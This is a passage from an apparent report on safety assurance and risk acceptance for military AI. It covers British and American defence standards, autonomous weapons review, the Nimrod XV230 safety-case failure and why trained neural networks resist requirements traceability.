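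Other criticism in autumn 2026 concerned what the ministry knows about its own use of AI. *UK MoD does not centrally track AI use in policy documents* (Thomas, 2026), a trade press article based on a Freedom of Information request, reported that the ministry leaves individual staff to verify AI-generated information. This is in tension with JSP 936, which requires products made with AI to be labelled as such. However, the policy exempts common office tools where the risk is low and makes users responsible for checking the output, so the lack of a central list is not necessarily a breach. Without such a list, though, it is hard for a senior officer to vouch for AI use across a whole organisation.

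The campaign group Action on Armed Violence had more serious complaints. In *Britain's military AI revolution*, Overton (2026) criticised secrecy, reliance on private contractors and weak safeguards. *Autonomous military targeting* (Overton, 2026), published the following month, covered British plans for autonomous targeting and the ministry's failure to record civilian harm. That failure affects risk acceptance because Def Stan 00-056 requires contractors who support a system in service to compare the actual risk to life with their estimate. If nobody records the death of a farmer whose van the network mistook for a missile launcher, the estimate will look correct even if it is badly wrong.

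The ministry published its position before these complaints were made. It says that understanding harm to civilians is a foundation of its policy, that people remain responsible for what AI does, and that novel or contentious uses may need ministers' approval. These are commitments about procedure, and the critics mostly doubt that anyone outside the ministry can tell whether officials keep them.

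### The American signatures

Under MIL-STD-882E, an authorised official must accept each risk before anyone exposes people, equipment or the environment to it. The US Department of Defense named those officials for acquisition programmes in its Instruction 5000.88, *Engineering of Defense Systems* (2020). The component acquisition executive, the top buying official in a component such as the Army or the Navy, accepts High risks. Serious risks require acceptance at the level of the programme executive officer, who oversees a group of related programmes. The programme manager accepts Medium and Low risks.

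Before an official accepts a High or Serious risk, a representative of the users must formally concur. Under 882E, this representative must be at a level equivalent to that official, so a programme executive can't rely on a junior officer's agreement. For Medium and Low risks, the representative takes part in the process but need not formally concur.

The choice of unit therefore affects who can accept the risk. The aircraft's risk is High when counted over its lifetime, so the component acquisition executive must accept it, but Serious when counted per landing, so an official one level lower can. If a programme could justify a Medium grade, its own manager could accept the risk, and the users would lose the right to withhold their concurrence.

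A local rule shows how much a label can do. The Arnold Engineering Development Complex, based at Arnold Air Force Base in Tennessee, tests engines and aircraft in wind tunnels and other large facilities. Its supplement to the US Air Force's *The Department of the Air Force Mishap Prevention Program* (2026), dated 1 May 2026, converts the four levels of 882E into three:

| Level in 882E | Label at Arnold | Who accepts it at Arnold | Review at least every |
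|---|---|---|---|
| High | High | Commander of the complex | Year |
| Serious | Medium | Head of a group or division | Two years |
| Medium or Low | Low | Head of a squadron | Three years |

A hazard rated Serious elsewhere in the department is therefore rated Medium at Arnold, and a group or division head can accept it without consulting anyone outside the complex. The commander can accept even a High risk without first getting outside agreement. Two higher safety offices are told within five working days of the decision.

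There is a fair case for relabelling hazards this way. The rules cover hazards in the complex's own facilities and activities, whose managers know the equipment well, and the supplement states the conversion openly. Relabelling a hazard also does not change what anyone must do to control it. But a label can mislead when it appears without its scale. A visiting official who knew only 882E and saw "Medium" in a list of hazards would think a programme manager could accept the risk.

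At Arnold Air Force Base, the US Air Force treats a Serious software risk as High, so the commander must be the one to accept it. Two hazards with the same MIL-STD-882E grade can therefore go to different people because one comes from a valve and the other from a program. A neural network used for landing would count as software, which would help bring it to the commander's attention.

The complex also limits how much credit a project can claim for human oversight. Its safety rules put the human error rate in safety-critical work at between 0.001 and 0.1. A project that relies on a person as a main safeguard can't claim a mishap probability below the middle grade, C. The remote pilot in the earlier example missed 20 people in 1,000, a rate of 0.02, which is well inside that range. Signs, training and protective equipment can't be the only main safeguards. JSP 936 sets no such fixed limit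 for a British project that lowers its ethical rating by promising that a person will watch the screen.

### Autonomous weapons

Autonomous weapons go through a further review under US Department of Defense Directive 3000.09, *Autonomy in Weapon Systems*, reissued in 2023. The review covers weapons that, once activated, can select and engage targets without further action by an operator. Three senior officials must approve such a weapon before formal development begins: the under secretary for policy, the under secretary for research and engineering, and the vice chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff. The weapon needs approval again before it is fielded, with the under secretary for acquisition and sustainment replacing the under secretary for research and engineering.

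These officials look at whether commanders and operators can exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", and whether the design and testing make unintended engagements unlikely. Their review does not replace the acceptance of ordinary mishap risk, so someone must still sign for risks such as the weapon exploding in storage. The 2023 edition exempts several kinds of system, including some operator-supervised weapons that defend bases and ships against incoming attacks and do not select people as targets. The deputy secretary of defense can waive the senior review for urgent military need.

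The supply aircraft would not need this review under the American Directive 3000.09, because it carries no weapon. Under Britain's JSP 936, the seniority of the approver depends on the ethical risk left after controls, and a project can argue that this risk is low. The American test depends instead on what the weapon does, so a programme whose weapon picks its own targets needs the three approvals however good its safeguards are. The project can still argue over definitions, such as whether an operator chose the target or only approved a list that the software had drawn up.

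### When the supplier holds the evidence

In either country, the official who signs for a purchased model accepts a risk that someone else understands better. Developers of frontier AI generally approve the release of their own models, but a defence buyer must make its own decision about a particular military use, often with less information than the developer had.

On paper, the Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 requires the same level of confidence in AI from outside as in AI that the ministry or its contractors built for the purpose. The supplier of a safety-related model must show that it has the right people, processes and experience, and provide evidence for the safety argument. If it builds on somebody else's software, it must argue convincingly that this does not undermine confidence in the result. JSP 936 also requires a record of where all the training and test data came from, partly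 in case an adversary has planted something in it. Before an existing model is reused, the risk owner must have enough information about its assumptions, known errors and intended operating conditions to understand the risk.

If the aircraft's contractor took a general-purpose image model from another company and retrained it on a few thousand pictures of clearings, it can account for those pictures but probably not for the millions that the other company used. It may not know whether any of those showed people lying under trees. The duty holder then has test results for the finished network but little idea of what might cause it to fail outside the tests. If the other company is foreign, the RAISO must be satisfied that the model meets British policy, and export controls may limit what anyone can inspect.

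The ministry accepts that the same assurance is harder to achieve for commercial tools than for bespoke software, and that its own teams may have to make up for missing evidence. Contracts should cover access to data and algorithms through the life of the system, which a buyer can demand far more easily before signing. A project that can't comply with part of the policy may adapt it, if it assesses and manages the added risk. The covering note describes the policy as in many ways an ideal end state. This flexibility is realistic, but it leaves the accountable person to decide how much missing evidence to accept.

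Buyers are still learning how to use the power they have. The Ministry of Defence praised some suppliers in 2025 for unusually conscientious work, but its organisations also reported a pressing need for more consistent contract terms and for experts who could judge what suppliers told them. In the United States, *Business of Military AI*, a report from the Brennan Center (a law and policy institute), describes companies gaining influence over how the government buys, tests and oversees technology in which they have a financial stake. Some of this influence is hard to avoid because the companies know the models best, which is a good reason for buyers to keep their own testers.

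A supplier may also want a say in how the buyer uses its model. Anthropic, the American developer of the Claude models, sought assurances that the Pentagon would not use Claude for autonomous weapons or for mass surveillance of Americans. The government refused any restrictions, and the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk. On 25 September 2026 a federal appeals court upheld the designation by two votes to one. On 13 October Anthropic asked the full court to rehear the case (The Next Web, *Anthropic asks the full appeals court to rehear its Pentagon case*, 2026).

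The majority accepted the government's argument that Anthropic's ability to influence its models was a security risk, according to the law firm Herbert Smith Freehills Kramer in *Supply Chain Risk Designation Upheld* (2026). The concern is reasonable for anyone who has to sign for a system, because test results describe only the version tested, and a supplier who can alter the model afterwards can make them worthless. But this is a reason to control updates, and it would apply to any supplier with that ability, whatever uses the supplier objected to.

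Anthropic's position also has a parallel in safety practice, where a safety case holds only for a stated use and a supplier who knows a model's weaknesses may have good grounds for ruling out some uses. But in defence the customer accepts the risk and answers for it, and a ban on surveillance is more a policy limit than a finding about reliability. Not all courts have sided with the government. In August a federal court in California found that a parallel designation, under a different law, was unconstitutional retaliation for the company's speech. The appeal ruling still stood in mid-November.

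## Nimrod XV230 and whether safety cases make systems safer

The RAF's Nimrod XV230 had a safety case. The manufacturer did two of the three phases of the work, a Ministry of Defence project team did the third, and an independent adviser signed it off. On 2 September 2006 the aircraft, which had not come under enemy fire, caught fire and exploded over Afghanistan, killing all 14 people on board. The barrister Charles Haddon-Cave examined the causes in *The Nimrod Review* (2009), which most British guides to safety cases now cite. He worked in ministry premises with some seconded ministry staff, but Pennington, in *Normalisation of Deviance*, thought the review's conclusions left no doubt about Haddon-Cave's independence.

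### The fire

The Nimrod was a maritime reconnaissance aircraft derived from the De Havilland Comet, and XV230 entered service in 1969. The review's executive summary, which Parallel Project Training reprinted as *Haddon Cave Report Into The Loss Of RAF Nimrod Xv230*, places the fire in a "dry bay", a compartment beside a fuel tank. A duct carrying very hot air ran through the bay. Fuel probably overflowed from another tank during air-to-air refuelling, ran back along the outside of the fuselage and seeped into the bay through the joints.

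Eleven minutes after refuelling, the crew had warnings of fire in the bomb bay and smoke under the floor, according to Aerossurance's *Loss of RAF Nimrod MR2 XV230 and the Haddon-Cave Review*. Within another minute the fire had breached the pressure hull. The crew turned towards Kandahar. They could not reach the burning bay, which had no automatic extinguisher.

Engineers had created the danger in three steps, fitting the duct in about 1969, adding an air-conditioning unit fed by it in about 1979, and installing permanent refuelling equipment in about 1989. The Military Aviation Authority's *Manual of Air System Safety Cases* says it is "at least as likely as not" that no part of the aircraft failed that day. The valve released fuel and the duct was hot, both as designed. Testing each part separately would not have found the hazard, because it came from where the parts were placed.

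Business & Human Rights Resource Centre's *BAE Systems, QinetiQ Blamed in U.K. for Nimrod Crash* quotes the manufacturer, BAE Systems, which responded that the cause "will never finally be determined". This is partly fair, because enemy forces cut short the work at the crash site, most of the wreckage later disappeared, and Haddon-Cave could only rank three possible sources of fuel. But he had no doubt that the duct ignited the fuel.

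### What the safety case claimed

Regulations introduced in September 2002 required a safety case for every military aircraft. BAE Systems had started the Nimrod's safety case in 2001, and the project team finished it in 2005. QinetiQ, a defence technology company, was the independent adviser. BAE Systems left 40 per cent of the hazards "open", meaning unresolved, and 30 per cent "unclassified". Hazard H73, the risk of fire from the hot duct, was in both groups.

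At handover meetings in 2004, BAE Systems gave the impression that it had completed the work. Haddon-Cave found that it deliberately did not disclose how many hazards it had left open, many of them with only a vague recommendation for further work. The project team then graded the remaining hazards itself and called H73 "tolerable", which Haddon-Cave considered plainly wrong. QinetiQ signed off the work without reading any of BAE Systems' reports.

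The Military Aviation Authority lists several places where the safety case did not match the aircraft:

| Claim in the safety case | The actual aircraft |
|---|---|
| A fire detection and suppression system protected the bay | The bay had neither |
| The duct was in use only while the engines started | It was routinely in use throughout flight |
| Insulation kept the surface of the ducting cooler | The insulation had gaps, and some ducting had none |
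| A fuel coupling would leak once in a million flying hours | The fleet had 30 coupling leaks a year in 1988 and about one a fortnight by 2006 |

If the last claim is read as a rate for a whole aircraft, the fleet would have to fly 30 million hours a year to have 30 leaks, which would take more than 3,400 Nimrods flying day and night. The false claim about fire suppression may have done more harm, since anyone who believed it had less reason to worry about how a fire might start.

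Haddon-Cave concluded that a competent safety case would have identified the fire risk and prevented the loss. Much of the evidence was available at the time, although such judgements are easier to make after an accident. The ministry had records of the leaks, and a duct on another Nimrod, XV227, ruptured in November 2004, before the safety case was finished.

### How so many people missed it

Those involved assumed that the Nimrod was "safe anyway" because it had flown for 30 years. A long record is evidence only about the aircraft as it was and as crews used it during that time. The permanent refuelling equipment was only about 12 years old when work on the safety case began, and crews had flown the ageing fleet much harder since the late 1990s, over Kosovo, Afghanistan and Iraq. The record also included the loss of at least three Nimrods, one of which its crew ditched with a fire they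 could not put out. People had also come to treat the fuel leaks of the 1970s and 1980s as normal.

Assuming that an aircraft is already safe also changes the purpose of the work, because an open hazard then looks like unfinished paperwork and completing the document becomes the goal. Haddon-Cave called the result "paper safety", a culture of producing documents that declare equipment safe at the expense of making it safe. In *Zen and the Art of Safety Case Maintenance in the Post-Nimrod World* (2017), he told nuclear engineers that the problem went well beyond the Nimrod. Consultants padded military safety cases to justify their invoices and gave trivial hazards as much space as catastrophic ones. The Nimrod's own case was fully accessible from only one computer terminal, at a BAE Systems site.

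Outsourcing made the errors harder to catch. The manufacturer knew the design, so involving it was reasonable, but no aircrew or engineers from RAF Kinloss, the Nimrod's base, took part. Very few of them knew the safety case existed, though any of them could probably have corrected the claim about when the duct was hot. The ministry's project team put a fairly junior person in charge with too little supervision, and failed to read BAE Systems' reports carefully. In Haddon-Cave's words, it "outsourced its thinking". He partly blamed years of cuts and reorganisation, including a target for the ministry's logistics organisation to reduce its costs by 20 per cent in five years.

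QinetiQ should have been the safeguard against this. It never clarified its role, and it sent a poorly briefed representative to the critical handover meeting, where it asked no intelligent questions. Its signature was probably worse than none, because it gave others reason to believe that somebody had checked. The project team also failed to properly appoint an independent safety adviser to audit the case. QinetiQ later said it would seek to learn from the review's findings.

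Experts had described these problems before. At Lord Cullen's inquiry into the Ladbroke Grove rail crash, a former railway inspector said auditors tended to "chase paper trails" and seldom asked whether a safety case was adequate. Cullen began publishing his findings in 2001, the year BAE Systems started work on the Nimrod.

### The reforms and the "risk case"

The ministry accepted most of Haddon-Cave's recommendations. It named the duty holders who now answer for risk to life in military flying, and in April 2010 it set up the Military Aviation Authority (MAA) as a separate regulator. In 2012 the MAA External Audit Panel's *MAA Progress Against Haddon-Cave Recommendations* found that duty holders understood their responsibilities, but that the ideas still had to take hold at lower levels. The new regulator had never been fully staffed.

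Haddon-Cave wanted to keep the method behind safety cases but replace them with "risk cases", defined as "reasonable confirmation that risks are managed to ALARP". Each type of aircraft would have one short risk case for its whole life, owned by the regulator and backed by a single register of risks. The regulator and the armed forces would write it themselves instead of paying industry to, and the people who fly and maintain the aircraft would have a major role. He wanted risk cases to be "SHAPED", which stands for succinct, home-grown, accessible, proportionate, easy to understand and document-lite.

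The name "risk case" was meant to change where the writer starts. A safety case for the supply aircraft begins with the claim that it is acceptably safe to land by itself, whereas a risk case might begin with the fact that the network misses 8 in 10 people in orange rain capes, and then describe what the army is doing about it. John McDermid and Tim Kelly of the University of York had suggested much the same change without a new name. They thought a safety case should argue that the risks are under control and show where more work is needed.

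The ministry rejected the new name because people across defence and civil industry already understood "safety case", and a second term could confuse them. It also departed from Haddon-Cave on ownership. Duty holders own the case once an aircraft is in service, manufacturers still supply the initial design case, and the regulator audits. A good argument for this arrangement is that a regulator that owned the case would be checking its own work.

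The name "risk case" was rejected but most of the principles were not, although Feakins and colleagues describe risk cases as reviewed and rejected. The ministry accepted the definition of a risk case for aviation in 2009, and the Military Aviation Authority said that the next issue of Def Stan 00-056 would include it. Yet both the standard and the Authority's manual now define a safety case as a structured argument that a system is safe.

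It isn't clear whether safety cases became shorter, because the auditors did not check this in detail. The Military Aviation Authority later found that many cases for military aircraft were still collections of evidence with no argument connecting it to the claim. It commissioned research, completed in 2016, and rewrote its guidance to put the argument first. Shortening a case does not fix this problem, and cutting the wrong pages could make it worse.

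### Does arguing for safety invite bias?

Nancy Leveson, a safety engineer at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology (MIT), thinks safety cases have a more fundamental problem than poor execution. The best-known statement of her view is *The Use of Safety Cases in Certification and Regulation* (Leveson, 2016), which others date to 2011. Her main concern is confirmation bias, the tendency to look for evidence that supports a conclusion one already holds. *Developing Compelling Safety Cases* (2025) presents this concern as an echo of Haddon-Cave's criticisms.

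The argument is that engineers whose task is to show that a system is safe will look for evidence that it is, and will usually find some. A regulator who then reads their case may adopt the same way of thinking instead of challenging it. This could happen with the landing network's trial record. Ten misses in 1,000 support a claim that misses are rare, and somebody looking for support has no reason to sort the misses by clothing and find the problem with the capes.

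*Confirmation Bias within Safety Case Arguments* (Hobbs, 2015) reports research findings that it is extremely difficult, or even impossible, to produce a safety case free of this bias. Haddon-Cave had a related worry about Goal Structuring Notation, which puts the desired conclusion at the top of the diagram before anyone has supported it. He had seen diagrams several yards long and warned of a "false comfort in complexity". The notation remained popular. Feakins and colleagues cite evidence from 2014 that three-quarters of UK military aircraft had a safety case written in it.

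The MIT Energy Initiative's *Risk Management in the Oil and Gas Industry* makes another criticism, describing a "Paperwork Culture" in which employees write elaborate arguments that a system is safe but spend little time making it safe.

Some practitioners doubt that the bias is specific to safety cases. In *The Next Accident Awaits* (2014), an exchange on a mailing list for safety engineers, Peter Ladkin asked why civil aviation's approved engineering representatives did not suffer from it too. A contributor to *Contextualizing & Confirmation Bias*, on the same list, knew companies that presented the same case for the same equipment to civil aviation authorities and to safety-case regulators, and he saw no systematic bias among the assessors. If the evidence and people are much the same, the form of the argument may matter less than Leveson supposes. But this is one person's experience,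 and assessors who shared a bias would find it hard to notice.

In *Safety Cases*, Habli, Alexander and Hawkins reject criticism that assumes engineers write a safety case only at the end of development, though they accept that confirmation bias is a credible risk. Engineers who begin the argument early can still change the design, but starting late tends to produce what Kelly calls an "apologetic safety case", in which they argue that a fault is acceptable because nobody can afford to fix it.

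The usual safeguards are counter-evidence and independent challenge, which address Leveson's concern directly. Def Stan 00-056 provides for both, and Kelly adds that reviewers need different skills from authors and too often lack them. But the Nimrod had versions of both safeguards, since the leak records contained counter-evidence and the independent adviser was present. The safeguards depend on somebody who is willing to find a problem and has enough time and authority to pursue it.

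Leveson's objection is strongest when the people writing a safety case need approval and believe they already know the answer. A different format would not necessarily remove the problem. The project team's worst decision was to grade H73 as tolerable, and the American process relies on the same kind of grading. A team convinced that an aircraft is safe can write "remote" in a risk matrix as easily as it can write a biased argument. Critics have since raised similar concerns about AI developers' safety cases.

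### The evidence on effectiveness

There is little research on whether safety cases prevent accidents. Habli and colleagues conclude that the empirical evidence for the method's value is weak. They have little reason to understate its benefits, since they work at the University of York, where much of the modern method originated.

The main study they discuss is a 2017 review for NASA by Rinehart, Knight and Rowanhill. It used published literature and interviews to identify seven claims about the benefits of safety cases, including that they are more comprehensive than conventional methods alone and organise information better. The interviewees were reporting on their own work, and the literature contained very little systematic measurement. The York researchers describe accounts of large projects that used safety cases, such as the Channel Tunnel, as "little more than detailed anecdotes".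 A later paper by Graydon turned the claims into testable hypotheses, which is useful but does not show whether the claims are true.

The loss of Nimrod XV230 is also weak evidence, in this case against safety cases. Inquiries investigate accidents, so they find the safety cases that failed and miss any that prevented a fire because an engineer noticed a gap in the argument and moved a pipe. Despite his criticism, Haddon-Cave called safety cases "invaluable" when properly used.

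Serious accidents are too rare for accident counts to show, in practice, whether safety cases make systems safer. Suppose safety cases halve the rate of fatal crashes, from 1 in 100,000 flying hours to 1 in 200,000, and a researcher compares two fleets that are identical except that only one has a safety case. To have a four-in-five chance of detecting the difference at the 5 per cent significance level, the researcher would have to observe the fleets for long enough to expect about 46 crashes in the fleet without a safety case and 23 in the other. With 20 aircraft in each fleet, each flying 500 hours a year, this would take about 460 years.

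Habli and colleagues point out that other safety methods also mostly lack such proof. They therefore want to compare safety cases with other ways of spending the same money. One study they outline would compare three approaches to aircraft software: a structured safety case, a detailed hazard log, and the records that a civil aviation software standard requires. Researchers would first use surveys, interviews and observation to find out whether engineers understood the hazards better, then count safety events over five years of operation.

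They also suggest that the answer may depend on the system. A more rigorous argument might add very little for conventional wheel-braking software but reduce accidents for an uncrewed aircraft that taxis by itself. This is plausible, since engineers have less experience of what can go wrong with such an aircraft, but it is untested, and the York researchers doubt that industry would pay for studies to test it. They think case studies in real companies are more practical, although these can't control for all the other differences between projects.

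It is also unclear how often reviewers catch bad reasoning. In 2006 Greenwell, Knight, Holloway and Pease published a taxonomy of fallacies in safety arguments, which gives reviewers a list of errors to look for but does not measure how many they would miss. There is also no reliable way to calculate how much confidence an argument deserves. Graydon and Holloway of NASA wrote in *An Investigation of Proposed Techniques for Quantifying Confidence in Assurance Arguments* that they knew of little evidence that any proposed method would give trustworthy results in practice. A method's inventors usually offered one worked example with a plausible answer, rather than a controlled experiment or a comparison with past cases.

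Researchers could give reviewers a safety case with known errors and count how many they find, which would be cheaper than counting crashes. The Nimrod safety case would suit this experiment because some of its errors are visible only to people who know the aircraft, while others, such as the open hazards, are visible to anyone who reads the reports. The result would not apply to reviewers who sign safety cases without reading them.

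## Why a trained model cannot be traced to its requirements

The Nimrod's safety case described a fire suppression system that the aircraft didn't have, and anyone who opened the bay could have seen the mistake. Software is harder to inspect, so engineers keep a record, called traceability, of which requirement each piece of code serves and which test checks it. For a trained model, this record is incomplete because engineers can't identify which requirement each learned parameter serves.

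### From a requirement to a line of code

The Ministry of Defence's JSP 936 describes the traditional chain. Engineers turn a requirement on the whole system into high-level software requirements, which state what the software should do. They break these down into low-level requirements, which state how the software should do it, then write the code and test it.

Most of the supply aircraft's software can follow this pattern. An invented chain for landing in wind might look like this:

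- System requirement: the aircraft must not land in wind too strong for it to control.
- High-level requirement: the software abandons a descent when the wind exceeds 25 knots.
- Low-level requirement: once a second, average the last ten wind readings, and command a climb if the average is above 25 knots or the last three readings are missing.
- Code: half a dozen lines that do this.
- Tests: an average of 24 knots, an average of 26 knots, and three missing readings.

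Engineers follow the links in both directions. They can start from a system requirement to check that someone has written and tested code for it, or start from the code to find out why each line is there. A line that serves no requirement is either a mistake or a sign that somebody forgot to write a requirement down. If trials show that 25 knots is too high, engineers can also use the links to find the lines to alter and the tests to repeat.

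Under Def Stan 00-056, contractors must link each safety requirement to its source, such as a hazard, and record the evidence that the system meets it. The UK Ministry of Defence warns that without these links, nobody can tell how the results of low-level work help show that the system meets its requirements. Lost or imprecise traceability can therefore "seriously undermine" the hazard log and the safety case.

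### Where the chain breaks

The chain for detecting people starts the same way. The system requirement is that the aircraft must not land on anybody. The high-level requirement is that the software reports "occupied" whenever a picture of the landing area shows a person. The low-level requirement should then specify how to recognise a person in a grid of coloured pixels.

To detect people, an engineer might begin with a rule that looks for an upright shape between one and two metres tall. That rule misses a soldier lying down and raises a false alarm at a fence post. Adding a rule about skin colour doesn't help with gloves, camouflage or a face turned away, and each exception leads to more exceptions. The project uses a neural network because nobody can write a complete set of rules.

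Suppose training produces a network with two million numbers. An engineer cannot usefully say which requirement any one of them serves, because each has a small effect on the result for almost every picture. Starting from the requirement is no easier, because nobody can point to the numbers that deal with, for example, people in orange rain capes. A reviewer reading the finished network therefore could not have noticed that it handled these people badly.

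The Ministry of Defence also says that machine learning often loses traceability in both directions at the low-level requirements, which makes it difficult to ensure that the software meets the system requirements passed to it. The Ministry treats this as a reason to ask whether a project should use AI at all. For major and higher-risk systems, it wants a recorded and agreed argument that weighs the risks of AI against those of other approaches.

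This problem affects only part of the aircraft's software. The ministry still expects ordinary traceability wherever engineers can break a requirement down directly. For example, they can specify the image size, allow the network half a second to return a result, and command a climb if no result arrives. They should also justify their design choices for the training procedure and trace those choices to requirements. The only link they cannot trace is the one between the requirements and the trained network, whose output determines whether the aircraft descends onto somebody.

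### What British contractors must show instead

Where a requirement can't be broken down in this way, the Ministry of Defence requires projects to show that the training algorithm and the data requirements together meet the "intent" of the high-level requirement. Engineers who can't write down what a person looks like can still specify which pictures the network must learn from. For example, a data requirement might call for 500 pictures of people lying down, a tenth of them partly hidden by branches. An auditor can trace that requirement up to the hazard and down to the actual pictures.

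The restored chain leads to the training material, but not to the network's behaviour. Five hundred pictures of orange capes would make it likely that the network had learned to recognise people wearing them, but would not prove it. Training optimises for the most correct answers overall, so the network can still get a rare case wrong if that improves its results on common ones.

"Intent" is also less precise than a rule. For example, it leaves open whether a picture showing only a boot at the edge of the clearing should count as showing a person in the landing area. A low-level requirement would have settled this before anyone wrote code. With a network, the people who label the training pictures decide, perhaps differently on different days, unless somebody gives them written instructions.

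JSP 936 contains several rules that make such gaps easier to find:

- The high-level requirements must describe the operating context, including how the training and test data should be distributed.
- A hazard analysis must cover the ways in which data can go wrong. Engineers must pass any new hazard back to the people responsible for the safety of the whole system.
- Where data may be sparse or missing, the project should say how to compensate.
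- Each requirement should come with a way to demonstrate it and a meaningful measure of acceptable performance.

Someone who had to describe the distribution of clothing worn on a landing ground might well have thought of rain capes. The rules can't guarantee this, because a list of clothing, like a list of hazards, may omit what nobody remembered.

Def Stan 00-056 has briefer notes on machine learning. In a note to clause 9.3, the UK Ministry of Defence requires the contractor to preserve the intent of any requirement it can't trace, and to set out its approach in the safety management plan. That gives the ministry a chance to object before there is a network to test. Under a note to the next clause, the contractor's alternative argument must keep the hazard log valid.

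The first of these notes refers readers to Def Stan 00-055, the companion standard for software. The Ministry of Defence's February 2026 code of practice for munitions and explosives, *Software and Programmable Hardware*, lists the six objectives in Issue 5 of that standard. Contractors must define safety requirements for the software, preserve their intent while breaking them down, and demonstrate that the software satisfies them. They must also find and mitigate hazardous behaviour, including hazards from the software's data, and reach a level of confidence that matches the software's contribution to risk. The sixth objective is to address the safety consequences of software that adapts, which would clearly apply to a network that kept learning in service.

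None of these objectives calls for a low-level requirement as such, so a contractor could meet them with a trained model. The code of practice is harder to apply to a trained model, because it doesn't mention machine learning and describes a rigorous development process as the only viable way to control hazards from software faults in munitions. The process must be more rigorous when the possible harm is worse. Part of its purpose is to ensure that code accurately reflects the requirements, but nobody can compare a trained network with its requirements in this way.

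Contractors take the details of the process from an open standard, one that is not specific to the military. The Ministry of Defence has already worked out how to adopt three such standards, and its first preference is the 2010 edition of IEC 61508, an international standard for safety-related electronics. A contractor that prefers a newer standard written for machine learning has to explain how it meets the six objectives, and an independent evaluator should then check the explanation. This safeguard is reasonable, but it gives contractors an incentive to choose an older standard that fits the network badly.

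### How the Americans grade software

The American method assumes that the reliability of software cannot be estimated in the same way as that of hardware, according to a clause of MIL-STD-882E quoted by LDRA, a software tool vendor. Tests on many winch cables show how often one wears out and snaps, but a fault in a program causes the same failure every time the right conditions occur, and only then.

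*MIL-STD-882E* therefore has programmes grade a software function by the severity of the accident it could cause and by how much control it has. Its five control categories run from "autonomous" to "no safety impact". Together with severity, the category gives a criticality index from 1 to 5, where 1 is the most demanding. The index sets the level of rigour, meaning the depth and breadth of the analysis and testing that the software needs. For an accident that could kill somebody, the scheme works like this:

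| Control category | What the software does | Index | Tasks required | Risk if tasks are incomplete |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1. Autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, and nothing can safely intervene | 1 | Analyse requirements, architecture, design and code; test safety in depth | High |
| 2. Semi-autonomous | Controls dangerous hardware, but an independent mechanism has time to intervene | 1 | As above | High |
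| 3. Redundant fault tolerant | Gives commands that something else must complete, with independent protection against each hazard | 2 | As above, without the code | Serious |
| 4. Influential | Supplies information for a decision, but nobody has to act on it to prevent an accident | 3 | Analyse requirements and architecture; test safety in depth | Medium |
| 5. No safety impact | Neither controls dangerous hardware nor supplies safety information | 5 | None | None |

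(The table simplifies the definitions. Category 2, for example, also covers some displays that require an operator to act at once.)

Under the last column, if a programme leaves out a task required at index 1, it must record the software's contribution to risk as High. The programme manager must then decide in writing whether to pay for the missing work or prepare a formal case for accepting a High risk.

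In the ordinary risk matrix, an engineer can write "remote" out of ignorance and get a lower risk grade, whereas under the software rules missing analysis raises the grade. But the software grade does not measure how often the software fails. If nobody has completed the tasks, a network that misses one person in ten is graded High, and so is one that misses one in a million.

### A task nobody can usefully do

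If the landing network decides alone whether to descend, it belongs in category 1. It moves to category 2 if a remote pilot has time to stop the descent, but the index stays at 1, so the programme still has to analyse the code.

The American services' *Software System Safety Implementation Process and Tasks Supporting MIL-STD-882E* (JS-SSA, 2018) sets out the detailed tasks. For index 1, a common technique is modified condition/decision coverage, in which engineers choose tests to show that each condition in a decision can change the outcome by itself. The wind rule has two conditions, so three tests are enough: calm air with good readings, strong wind with good readings, and calm air with missing readings.

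The code that runs a neural network repeatedly multiplies and adds. It has few branches for a tester to explore, because the network's decisions aren't written out in the code. One photograph of empty grass might exercise nearly every line, so an engineer could report excellent code coverage without having learned anything about whether the network recognises people.

Testing every possible input is impractical. Even a black-and-white picture of 100 by 100 dots, each with 256 possible shades, has about 10 to the power of 24,000 possible versions. In *Functional Hazard Analysis and Subsystem Hazard Analysis of Artificial Intelligence/Machine Learning Functions*, Nagy and Sivapragasam (2021) judged that exhaustive testing would take so long that it is almost impossible even for small systems. They also argued that existing techniques could not analyse a trained model, and concluded that a learned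 function at index 1 would probably never complete its required tasks.

A strict programme would therefore record the landing network as High, whatever its trial results, and send it up for acceptance. A less strict one could run the coverage tests on the network's multiplication and addition, mark the code analysis as complete, and have no unfinished task to report, even though it had the same network and knew no more about it. The Nimrod team faced much the same temptation when an open hazard looked like unfinished paperwork.

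### Giving the network less control

In Navy research, Nagy and Sivapragasam examined this problem using an invented system in which two robots carry hazardous packages to one person and must arrive together. Near the end of the journey, a neural network trained on artificial images recognises the recipient from the side and takes over navigation. They treated delivery to the wrong person as a catastrophic accident.

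The early part of the American analysis worked without change, because an engineer can find out whether a function matters for safety, and how much control it has, without knowing whether it contains machine learning. The engineer ran into trouble with the tasks that followed.

The main advice was to give the learned function less control. Developers should first show that they need machine learning, for example by considering whether conventional code could handle the problem if it were split into smaller pieces. They should then explain why a person or a conventional device can't check the result. If no check is possible, they should document the technique's weaknesses and the source of the training data. The remaining recommendations concern corrupted inputs and how well the data represent real operations.

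For a catastrophic hazard, the aim is to reach category 3. The landing network would then only recommend a descent, and independent protection would have to confirm that the ground was clear. The index changes from 1 to 2, so the programme no longer has to analyse the code.

It would be easy to call this a way round the rule, since the network is exactly as hard to understand as before. But if the heat-sensing camera really does find most of the people whom the network misses, fewer people die, and the lower index reflects a safer aircraft. (A safety monitor, a simpler part that overrides the network when it leaves safe limits, is another way to use the same idea.)

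Category 3 also leaves a problem unsolved, because index 2 still requires an analysis of the software's design. One open question listed in the Navy research is what it means to analyse the architecture, design or code of an AI system when even its developer has a limited understanding of how the network works. The programme has removed the task that most obviously fails, but it may have no clear way to do the design analysis that remains.

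Local rules can remove even the benefit of the lower grade. If the tasks at index 2 are incomplete, the standard risk falls only from High to Serious, and the US Air Force rules at Arnold still treat a Serious software risk as High.

The same research describes the interested parties in a table. Safety engineers know that an AI system matters for safety but have no set of tasks to apply to it. The programme manager is under pressure to meet a military requirement and accepts the risk. The service member who uses the system assumes that it is safe.

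### New tasks and a different kind of analysis

Navy engineers have since proposed tasks designed for AI. *Tips for CDRLs/requirements when acquiring/developing AI-enabled systems* (Nagy, 2022) sets out 14 tasks across five stages of development. *Determining Safety Risks for Artificial Intelligence/ Machine Learning (AI/ML) Enabled Systems* (Green, 2023) lists these stages as requirements, architecture, algorithm design, algorithm code and testing. The tasks a programme performs depend on the confidence it needs, and each task gives developers questions for judging the function's safety and reliability.

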